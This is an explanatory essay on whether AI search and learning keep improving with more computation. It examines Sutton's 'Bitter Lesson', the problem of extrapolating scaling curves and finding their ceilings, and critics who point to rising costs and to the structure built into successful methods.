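# Do search and learning keep improving without limit as computation grows?

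## What it means for a method to keep improving with computation

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system by using more computation instead of redesigning it. A chess program usually plays better if it examines more positions before each move. A language model, which predicts and produces text, usually predicts better if its developers make it larger and train it on more text. Researchers plot these gains against the computation used, and AI developers extrapolate from the plots to decide how to spend their next training budget.

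How far the gains continue is disputed. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) wrote that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation, while knowledge that people build into a system eventually holds it back. Testing the claim about scaling requires first defining "arbitrarily" and deciding what counts as performance.

### Search, learning and built-in structure

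Search uses computation to generate and compare candidate moves, plans or answers before choosing one. A chess program evaluating a capture plays out the opponent's replies and its own answers to them, then picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest defence. With more computation, it looks further ahead. Language models can also search, for instance by writing a hundred answers to one mathematics problem and keeping one. Picking the right one requires a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an answer is correct.

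Learning uses computation and data to adjust a system's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it performs better. A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, and each time it misclassifies a message, training slightly adjusts the weights of the words in that message. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a passage, and training raises the probability of the actual next piece. A later stage is often reinforcement learning (RL), learning by trial and error from a reward. The model attempts a problem, a correct answer earns a reward, and training makes similar answers more likely.

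Built-in structure, also called inductive bias, means the assumptions or knowledge that designers fix in a system instead of letting it learn them. The standard example is convolution, in which an image-recognition network slides one small set of weights across the whole picture. Weights that respond to a cat's ear in the top left corner therefore also respond to one in the bottom right, which a network without convolution has to learn from examples. Convolution guarantees a form of equivariance, meaning that transforming the input (here, shifting it) transforms the output to match.

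*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) describes such structure as "training data in disguise", because more data can make up for its absence. The paper also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm does best on every kind of data. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, so every learning system has some built-in structure that favours one rule over the others. The disagreement is over how much structure to build in and what kind.

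### Compute and logarithmic axes

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, in training or in use. A common estimate for training language models, used in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. By this estimate, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Other studies count hours of processor time, which is a fair substitute as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

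A scaling curve plots performance against compute, data or model size. These quantities range over many powers of ten, so the horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, with the same distance from 1 to 10 as from 10 to 100. This makes progress look cheaper than it is. Suppose a run costing $1,000 scores 50 percent, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points. The chart shows a straight line, but a score of 60 percent costs $10,000 and 80 percent costs $1 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) makes the general point that a straight line on such a chart means costs grow exponentially for constant gains.

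### Three readings of "scales arbitrarily"

On the no-limit reading, a method can reach any level of performance with some finite amount of compute. Experiments alone cannot establish this, because every experiment stops somewhere. A supporter would need to explain, from how the method works, why the gains from successive tenfold increases in compute add up without limit.

The best-possible reading is weaker and requires only that, with enough computation, performance gets arbitrarily close to the best that any method could achieve on the task. To show this, a researcher has to know what the best possible performance is and that the method's limit equals it. The shape of a performance curve isn't enough. Accuracy might level off at 90 percent because the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, or because the method can never solve that tenth, and the two curves could look identical.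 Sometimes a proof is possible. Chess is a finite game, so a program that searched every line of play to its end would play perfectly, although the computation needed is far beyond any real computer.

On the so-far reading, "keeps improving" means that performance has risen over all the compute anyone has tried. Ordinary measurements can support this claim, provided that compute is what changed between the runs and that each run was a fair trial of the method. A fair trial can require extensive tuning. Lourie and colleagues estimated scaling curves from language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training configurations (learning rates and similar settings) they tried at each scale. With 4 configurations there was no visible curve, and 16 were still too few for a reliable one. With 256, the curve was accurate enough to predict the loss of larger models. A flat or ragged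 scaling curve can therefore result from poor tuning rather than a limit of the method.

Sutton's evidence is historical, and he writes that search and learning "seem" to scale, which fits the reading that they have improved with computation so far. But his advice to researchers assumes that these methods will keep improving as computation becomes "very great".

### Why the measure matters

Accuracy and win rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so neither can improve without limit. The same is true of Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Pass@N also rises with N even when the model gets no better at solving problems. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. Without a verifier, the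 user still can't tell which answer to trust.

With loss, lower values are better. For language models, the usual loss is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. It is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, computed from the probability the model gave to the piece that actually followed. This loss has a floor above zero because many sentences could continue in several ways. Similarly, even the best forecaster of a fair coin can only assign a probability of one half to each side, so its loss is one bit per toss however much compute it uses. In the study of scaling, the floor, or irreducible loss, is the loss that remains however far a given method is scaled. It can be higher than the text's true unpredictability if the method cannot capture some pattern.

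Elo ratings, which come from chess, have no fixed top. They turn the difference D between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points implies an expected score of 76 percent, and a lead of 400 implies 91 percent. But a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. A program that wins every game against its pool has no finite rating under this formula, so its developers must find stronger opponents to measure further progress. Although the scale has no upper limit, two programs that both play perfectly can't gain on each other.

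The same results can show steady or slowing progress, depending on the measure. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, its rating rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But its expected score against that opponent rises from 50 percent to 76, 91 and then 97 percent over three such increases, flattening as it nears 100.

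### Three standard curves

The usual formula for loss is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = L_inf + A·C^(−a)

Here C is compute, L_inf is the floor, A is the gap above the floor at C = 1, and a is the exponent that sets how fast the gap closes. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining gap by the same fraction, which is about 11 percent when a = 0.05. At that exponent, halving the gap takes roughly a million times more compute. The loss keeps falling as compute grows but never reaches the floor. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line only if the floor is zero or the analyst subtracts it first. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) therefore cautions that fitting a power law is not in general the same as fitting a line on such a chart. For a score that rises with compute, the gap is instead the distance below a ceiling, the highest performance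 that the curve approaches.

The sigmoid with a ceiling suits bounded scores:

P(C) = P_0 + (P_max − P_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

Performance starts at P_0, reaches half of its total gain at C_mid, and levels off at the ceiling P_max, while b sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted it to the RL training of language models in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and point out that far above C_mid it behaves like a power law approaching a ceiling.

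The log-linear rule is the simplest of the three:

P(C) = p + q·log10(C)

Under a logarithmic rule, performance rises by a fixed amount q for every tenfold increase in compute, with no ceiling. This rule must eventually fail for a bounded measure, but it can hold over a wide range first. Forethought observes that S-curves typically look quite straight between about 20 and 80 percent.

### How little a good fit reveals about the ceiling

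Suppose a developer measures accuracy while compute grows from 1 to 1,000 units, and sees it rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Three formulas describe the result:

- the line 0.30 + 0.10·log10(C), with no ceiling
- the sigmoid 0.9 / (1 + (31.6/C)^0.2), with a ceiling of 0.9
- the power law 1 − 0.7·C^(−0.081), with a ceiling of 1

| Compute | Line | Sigmoid | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
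| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.419 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 million | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.810 |

Over the measured range, the line and the sigmoid never differ by more than about 0.002. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 0.5 by about 0.016, so no realistic test would separate them. The power law stays within about 0.02 of both, a difference that only a careful experiment might detect. The line reaches a perfect score at 10 million units, and beyond that it predicts scores above 1, which are impossible.

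The power law has a higher ceiling than the sigmoid but is still below the sigmoid at 10 million units. It overtakes the sigmoid only after C = 10^9 and passes 0.9 near C = 10^10.4, more than ten million times beyond the last measurement. An excellent fit over three orders of magnitude doesn't establish whether the ceiling is 0.9 or 1, or whether there is one at all.

Real training runs show the same ambiguity. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with RL, once on mathematics problems and once on a mix of mathematics and coding. They fitted the log-linear rule and the sigmoid to the first 200 steps of each run, where the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear fit. The mixed run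 levelled off, and the log-linear fit increasingly overpredicted its scores.

The estimated ceiling also depended on how compute was counted. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the sigmoid's ceiling was 0.485 with compute measured in processor-hours and 0.380 in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that such fitted ceilings do not establish long-run performance.

Extrapolation sometimes works. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to data from the first half of a 100,000 processor-hour run and got a ceiling of 0.645. The run flattened out at about 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, and dropping some of the earliest points lowered that to 0.74. The forecast depended on choosing the right curve, and in this case the choice could be checked against the later data.

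Floors are no easier to estimate than ceilings. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted two curves to the same set of training runs. A single power law gave a floor of 1.042, while a curve with two power-law terms gave 0.106.

Even curves that share a formula can fit the data about equally well and give very different extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial data set on which two power laws with a floor both came within 1 percent of the smallest achievable fitting error. At 300 times the measured range, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75. On four sets of real training runs, they looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the field's standard procedure, and found 14-fold to 146-fold differences.

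Such errors grow as a forecast reaches further past the tested range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of that distance, and uncertainty about the floor widens it further. The paper proposes holding back some of the runs, repeating others from different random starting points, and checking whether the fitted curve predicts results that were not used to fit it. If the held-back runs are ten times larger than the rest, a success supports the curve over that factor of ten, but a forecast a thousand times further out still depends on the choice of formula.

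## Sutton's case that search and learning scale and built-in knowledge stalls

*The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's short essay from March 2019, argues from about 70 years of AI history and fits no curves. Its evidence is the outcome of four contests between programs that relied on their designers' knowledge and programs that relied on computation.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton's premise is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that most researchers work as though the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. If its cost halved every two years,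 the same budget would buy about six times as much after five years and about a thousand times as much after twenty.

He then makes four historical observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
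4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

Sutton concludes that general methods are very powerful if they keep improving with more computation, even when there is already a great deal of it. He also thinks the contents of minds, including people's notions of space, objects and symmetries, are too complex for anyone to write down. Designers should therefore, he argues, build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can discover good approximations to that complexity.

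Sutton's claim that using computation is the only thing that matters in the long run is sweeping, but he is careful elsewhere. He qualifies his claim about search and learning with "seem", and he allows that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates a hard reading, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The four observations support only the soft reading. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it needn't apply to the next 70 years.

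### Why knowledge would hold a system back

Part of the explanation is that researchers who spend hours writing chess rules have less time to make the search faster, and those who have committed to one approach are slow to leave it. These problems would exist even if the rules did the program no harm. A large laboratory could avoid much of the difficulty by giving the two approaches to separate teams.

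Sutton also claims that building human knowledge into a method complicates it and makes it less able to use extra computation. For example, a speech recogniser might rely on a fixed table of how each word sounds. Training on more recordings wouldn't change the table, and a faster computer would only look words up sooner. A recogniser that learns pronunciations from recordings could use the extra data and computation to improve. As compute grew, the first recogniser's performance would level off earlier.

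Sutton's deepest reason is that the world is endlessly complex. People pronounce a word differently depending on their accent, age and mood, so any finite table of pronunciations will be wrong for some speakers, and a system that relies on the table will keep making those errors however much computation it gets. This is the closest the essay comes to explaining a plateau, but the argument applies only to assumptions that are false or incomplete. A true assumption adds no such errors. If the laws governing a molecule are the same in every direction, a network with that symmetry built in loses no accuracy and needs less data, because it doesn't have to learn the symmetry. Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in, but gives no separate argument for leaving them out.

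Some steps of the argument are therefore better supported than others. The historical record shows that researchers built in knowledge and that programs with less of it later beat theirs in several fields. It also shows that computation became much cheaper up to 2019, but Sutton assumes that this will continue. He infers that the built-in knowledge caused the plateaus. Testing this would require running the same system with and without the knowledge at several levels of compute, and he reports no such comparison. He also assumes that search and learning can capture a complexity that human designers can't.

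### What the four examples can support

In chess, a program built on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In the 1970s, DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Hidden Markov models, which infer a likely sequence of words from the statistics of sounds, beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

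The chess example is not clear-cut. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and self-described outsider, wrote rough notes on the essay in which he calls Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, a hybrid of search and built-in knowledge. He points out that it examined up to about 200 million positions per second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features. Many of these came from chess experts, some of whom had analysed games that its predecessors lost. One feature adjusted the value of a rook behind a pawn that might soon make a capture, and Deep Blue's developers considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

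A defender of Sutton can answer that AlphaZero, a later program, had no hand-made features and became stronger than any human. The knowledge helped for a while and then became unnecessary, as Sutton's essay predicts. That is a fair answer, but it makes the 1997 match evidence that search and expert knowledge won together, not that search won alone. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

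Nielsen also objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective. It could mean 5 years or 100, so the claim doesn't help a researcher decide what to do over the next decade. Sutton gives a rough horizon, slightly longer than a research project, but his examples took longer than that. Computers beat the best players at Go two decades after chess, and statistical methods took over language processing "gradually over decades". An engineer with a five-year deadline could therefore accept the whole essay and still build in knowledge.

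A more serious problem is that Sutton picked his examples after the results were in and doesn't count the cases in which general methods failed. Suppose AI had seen 40 such contests, of which general methods won 20, built-in knowledge won 12, and 8 were undecided. An essay about four of those 20 wins would read the same if general methods had won all 40.

Nielsen offers cases that Sutton leaves out, including operating systems, pocket calculators, and the factoring of large whole numbers, where human insight into algorithms has brought far more progress than faster chips. The first example is weaker now that language models write a good deal of software, though what they write is still conventional code. One could reply that these aren't AI problems, but Nielsen regards that as defining the difficulty away. A better reply is that perhaps the lesson applies where the relevant knowledge is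 hard to write down. People can state exactly what a calculator should do, but nobody can do the same for recognising a face. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggested much the same limit. This version of the lesson is easier to defend, but accepting it means giving up Sutton's general advice against building in symmetries, since mathematicians can state many symmetries exactly.

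The best defence against the charge that Sutton selected his examples to fit his argument is the case of language models, which came later, so he could not have chosen it for its result. Econlib, an economics website, published a reassessment in February 2026 that counts language models in his favour. Earlier language software relied on linguistic rules, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and its successors use generic networks trained on vast amounts of text. But this is only one case, and Sutton himself doubts that it supports his argument.

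Sutton's vision example raises a different difficulty. He says that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself a built-in assumption about space. A few paragraphs later, he lists simple ideas about space among the things designers should leave out. His defenders can reply that convolution is one broad assumption in place of many narrow ones, that the network still learns what to look for, and that convolution doesn't prevent the use of more computation. On this view, the lesson is to build in less, but it doesn't tell designers when to stop removing assumptions, which matters a great deal in some fields. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, also quoted by Nielsen, described problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid of points, as nearly hopeless for standard deep learning unless researchers build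 in the symmetries.

Sutton's premise that computation will keep getting much cheaper may hold less well over time. Nielsen expects Moore's law to keep slowing, although he guesses that computation per dollar could still grow a millionfold or more over a few decades.

### Why Sutton doubts that language models follow the lesson

Many AI developers cite the essay to justify training ever larger language models. When Patel put this to him, Sutton replied that language models do use massive computation and improve with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

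Sutton also objects that a pretrained model learns what a person would write next, which he holds is different from learning what will happen. For example, a model trained on repair manuals learns that mechanics recommend tightening a certain valve, while a machine that tightens the valve and reads the pressure gauge learns what tightening does and can use the reading to correct its errors. Sutton told Patel that language models have no goal, so nothing in their normal use indicates that one output is better than another, and that they have no ground truth to check what they have learned against.

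Patel answered that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a substantive one, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive. Patel then pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but treated mathematics as a special case. A prover works out the consequences of assumptions it already has, whereas an agent in the physical world must learn the consequences of its actions.

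The concession matters because RL on problems with checkable answers gives a language model both a goal and a ground truth. This part of Sutton's criticism therefore applies to pretraining and much less to what developers do afterwards. A harsher critique, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, calls his account of language models deeply confused and rejects his claim that they have no goals.

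In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, argue that human data and human judgement both limit how far AI systems can improve. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. And if an expert grades a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. They would replace such grades with "grounded" rewards, which come from results in the world. For example, a fitness assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam scores.

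They also argue that the training data must improve as the agent does, and that any fixed method for producing synthetic data will soon fall behind. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language so that a computer can check the proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work and generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker.

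Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability" in the size of its network, the quantity of its experience and the time it spends thinking. But AlphaZero played board games, which a computer can simulate by the million. They acknowledge that agents of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems, and they note that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the physical world. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trial still takes as long as patients take to respond. A thousand times more computation produces roughly a thousand times more games of Go, but outside simulators the supply of experience doesn't grow in proportion.

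### The big world hypothesis and Oak Lab

Sutton's later work depends on the big world hypothesis, which he developed with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) or the optimal value function (which predicts future reward).

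A delivery robot that can store entry instructions for only 100 of a city's 10,000 buildings would know at most 1 percent of the city if its makers trained it once and then froze it. If it instead kept learning and spent each month on a single street of 80 buildings, it could overwrite last month's instructions and know nearly every building it visited. It would do better with the same memory because it would keep adapting to the part of the world it was in. Sutton made a similar point to Patel about new employees, who become useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them beforehand.

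If the hypothesis is right, an agent of fixed size can't get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on such problems, however long it trains. A larger agent gets closer, but a world that contains other agents of the same size is always bigger than any one of them. So learning may keep improving performance without ever reaching the optimum. The hypothesis counts against freezing a language model after training, but not against starting with one, since a developer could keep training the model on new data from its use. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network has already learned. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, reports that Sutton considers the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

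In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He was less critical in April 2025, when he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sequoia Capital reports that the founders think synthetic data is "a big mistake" and that Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

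Sutton does not argue that scale alone is enough. In *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, he described a system in which every component learns continually. The system tunes a separate learning rate for each weight and keeps creating new abstractions, but people still have to invent its design. In the interview with Patel, he also divided an agent into four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component and a model of how the world responds to actions. He would presumably call these meta-methods. But the essay gives no way to tell a meta-method from a theory of how minds work, and a critic could reasonably call the four-part agent such a theory.

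### Is pretraining on text a general method?

The main reply to Sutton is that pretraining is the kind of method his essay recommends. It uses one simple objective and a generic network, its designers don't build in grammar or facts, and it improves with more computation. Karpathy (2025) reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation. They take for granted that language models qualify, because scaling laws show that they improve with more computation.

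Rogers asks whose knowledge the lesson is about, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. In the essay's examples, designers wrote their own knowledge into the programs that lost. A language model, by contrast, learns from what millions of people have written. In the essay, Sutton counts learning from human material as a success for computation. He praises speech recognisers that learned from "huge training sets", which consist of recorded speech, usually with transcripts made by people. By the essay's 2019 standard, pretraining on text looks like learning, but in 2025 Sutton applied a stricter standard that requires the data to come from the agent's own experience.

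A good argument for the stricter standard is that a method can't keep turning computation into performance if it runs out of things to learn from, and building larger computers doesn't create more human text. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy agrees that the leading language models lack a single clean algorithm that developers could leave to learn from the world on its own, since people shape the training data, the fine-tuning and the rewards. But he doubts two common arguments for pure reinforcement learning, AlphaZero's success at Go and the way animals learn, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules and evolution has already shaped an animal's brain before it learns anything.

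Patel grants that most future computation may go into learning from experience, and asks why that learning shouldn't begin with a language model. RL can only reinforce successes that occur. An untrained system that solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts almost never earns a reward, but if pretraining raises the rate to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts produce about ten successes to learn from. In his later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation and RL lie on a continuum and compares pretrained models to fossil fuels, as a necessary intermediate step.

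Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge isn't bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. He said researchers get locked into the knowledge-based approach and are overtaken by others with more scalable methods, though he was speculating about why. AlphaZero supports him, since it learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, the earlier program that had used them. AlphaProof is harder to square with "always", because it started from human proofs and went on to generate about a thousand times as many of its own. Both systems also had a simulator or a proof checker to learn from. A stronger test would compare a system that learns only from its own experience with one that started from text, on an open-ended task that has no simulator or proof checker. Oak Lab is trying to build a system that learns only from its own experience, and in July 2026 it was still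 in its earliest stages.

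## The opposing cases: diminishing returns and missing structure

Most of Sutton's critics accept that more computation improves AI systems. Some object that each improvement costs a multiple of the one before, so progress will stall when nobody can pay for the next. Others object that the successful general methods have always had useful structure built in, and that some abilities will need more of it.

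### Each step costs a multiple of the last

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes the cost argument in a series of essays that begins with Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from curves that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, in which a language model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by a factor k such that

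k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

On OpenAI's chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises about a millionfold. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that for the halving after that, "probably it's game over". If the curve has a floor, each millionfold increase halves only the part of the loss above the floor, so the total loss falls even more slowly.

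Ord accepts that the curves are smooth and have lasted a long time, but he calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the compute it requires grows as the 20th power of the quality they want. He adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a perceptible leap over the previous model, but each used about 70 times as much compute.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Neil Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar conclusion from theory and from 1,058 research papers. In their theoretical argument, deep networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so four times the data requires sixteen times the compute. Statistical error falls at best as the inverse square root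 of the number of examples, so halving it requires at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute. In general, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as the inverse of error.

The published results were worse than this bound. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. When Thompson and colleagues instead measured the total capacity of the hardware used in training, the power was about 14. The table converts these powers, and Ord's, into the increase in compute needed to halve the error.

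| What is halved | Resource | Power | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss | Training compute | 20 | 1,048,576 times |
| Language-model loss | Parameters | 13 | 8,192 times |
| Language-model loss | Data | 11 | 2,048 times |
| ImageNet error | Training hardware | 14 | 16,384 times |
| ImageNet error | Compute per network pass | 9 | 512 times |
| Error, theoretical best case | Training compute | 4 | 16 times |

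Thompson and colleagues then extrapolated that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5 to 5 percent would take about 100,000 times more compute and raise the cost of training from about $1 million to $100 billion. An exponential formula fitted the data about as well and gave a cost of $10^19, a hundred million times higher. They concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets if current trends continued, and that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or accept stagnation.

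In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) also has diminishing returns. In benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, RL training compute typically had to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which a model uses to answer each question. He thinks developers could afford the first large increases only because they started from a very low base. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, scaling it up a hundredfold roughly doubles the total training bill, but a second hundredfold increase multiplies the bill by about 50. Using more inference compute instead raises the cost of every answer.

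In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord allowed that new kinds of scaling might take over as the old ones run out. He forecast that the boost to AI progress from compute scaling since 2020 will roughly halve. He is neutral on whether the published loss curves continue, because his argument depends only on their becoming too expensive to follow.

### Why rising costs might not stop progress

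Loss may be the wrong measure of what additional computation achieves. It averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token decides the result of a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 10 to 90 percent, and its other predictions stay the same, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss falls by only ln(9)/200, or about 0.011. A model might also lower its loss by predicting punctuation better, without solving any more problems. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability, but experiments are needed to show whether it usually does.

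Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year. Together they made effective compute grow twelvefold a year. A millionfold increase takes ten years at fourfold growth but less than six at twelvefold growth.

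Ord answers that algorithms change only the constant in front of the power law, so the next halving still takes a million times more compute than the last. This is correct, but if the constant falls threefold every year, the compute needed falls a millionfold in under 13 years, which puts the next halving within reach of a fixed budget. In practice, this depends on whether algorithmic progress continues at that rate. Thompson and colleagues estimated a slower rate, equivalent to ten times more compute every three years, and warned that finding better algorithms may take more and more compute.

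Epoch AI also replied to Ord directly, objecting that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast and that there is little data on RL scaling. The first point is a good answer to the worry that useful systems will remain expensive to run. It does less to address the worry about progress at the frontier, since each new advance can cost more than the last even as the price of existing capabilities falls sharply. The second point is fair, because Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 comes from one company's models.

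Finally, Ord concedes that steeply rising costs need not stop anyone if the results are valuable enough. He explains that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were impressed by the scaling curves because a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than any previous experiment had used, and because a system that could do much of the world's work would repay the expense. OpenAI has since published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple each year. Ord thinks it more likely that growing revenue paid for the compute than that the compute caused the revenue. If he is right, the charts don't show that a tenfold larger budget would have earned ten times as much.

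### Did general methods always contain structure?

A week after *The Bitter Lesson* appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked most of the human work in his own examples. Image-recognition networks succeeded with convolution, which people designed. He thought that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the resources needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

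Brooks also thought these networks needed more structure than they had. People have colour constancy, which lets them see a stop sign as red in most kinds of light. One network trained for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thinks no person would make that mistake, because speed limit signs are white. Developers could try to fix this with more labelled pictures, but he calls that "sleight of hand", because people still supply the knowledge when they choose and label the pictures and design the network and its training. His alternative lesson is to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

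This is a strong objection to the claim that general methods need no human effort, but Sutton's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Scaling depends on whether the effort has to grow as fast as the performance. One person can specify convolution in an afternoon and use it on a billion pictures, whereas someone has to write a new rule by hand for each new kind of sign. Labelling falls in between, since each picture takes some work but no expertise in vision. A reader who commented on Brooks's essay described the design problem well, saying that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions and keeps the correct ones.

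Thompson and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 1,000 input variables, only 10 of which affected the outcome. A model that used exactly those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a level of accuracy that a flexible model using all 1,000 reached with 1,500. An "expert" model with nine correct variables and one wrong one started well but levelled off, and a flexible model with a general preference for using few variables overtook it. Sutton's history of AI seems to follow the pattern of the expert model. The model with the right 10 variables is the exception, because the knowledge built into it was complete and didn't become a handicap however much data was added.

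### What the no-free-lunch theorem requires

Defenders of built-in structure often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. In a simple version, every input in a finite set has a yes-or-no label, and only predictions on inputs outside the training set count. All learning algorithms then have the same average accuracy across all possible labellings, if each labelling gets equal weight.

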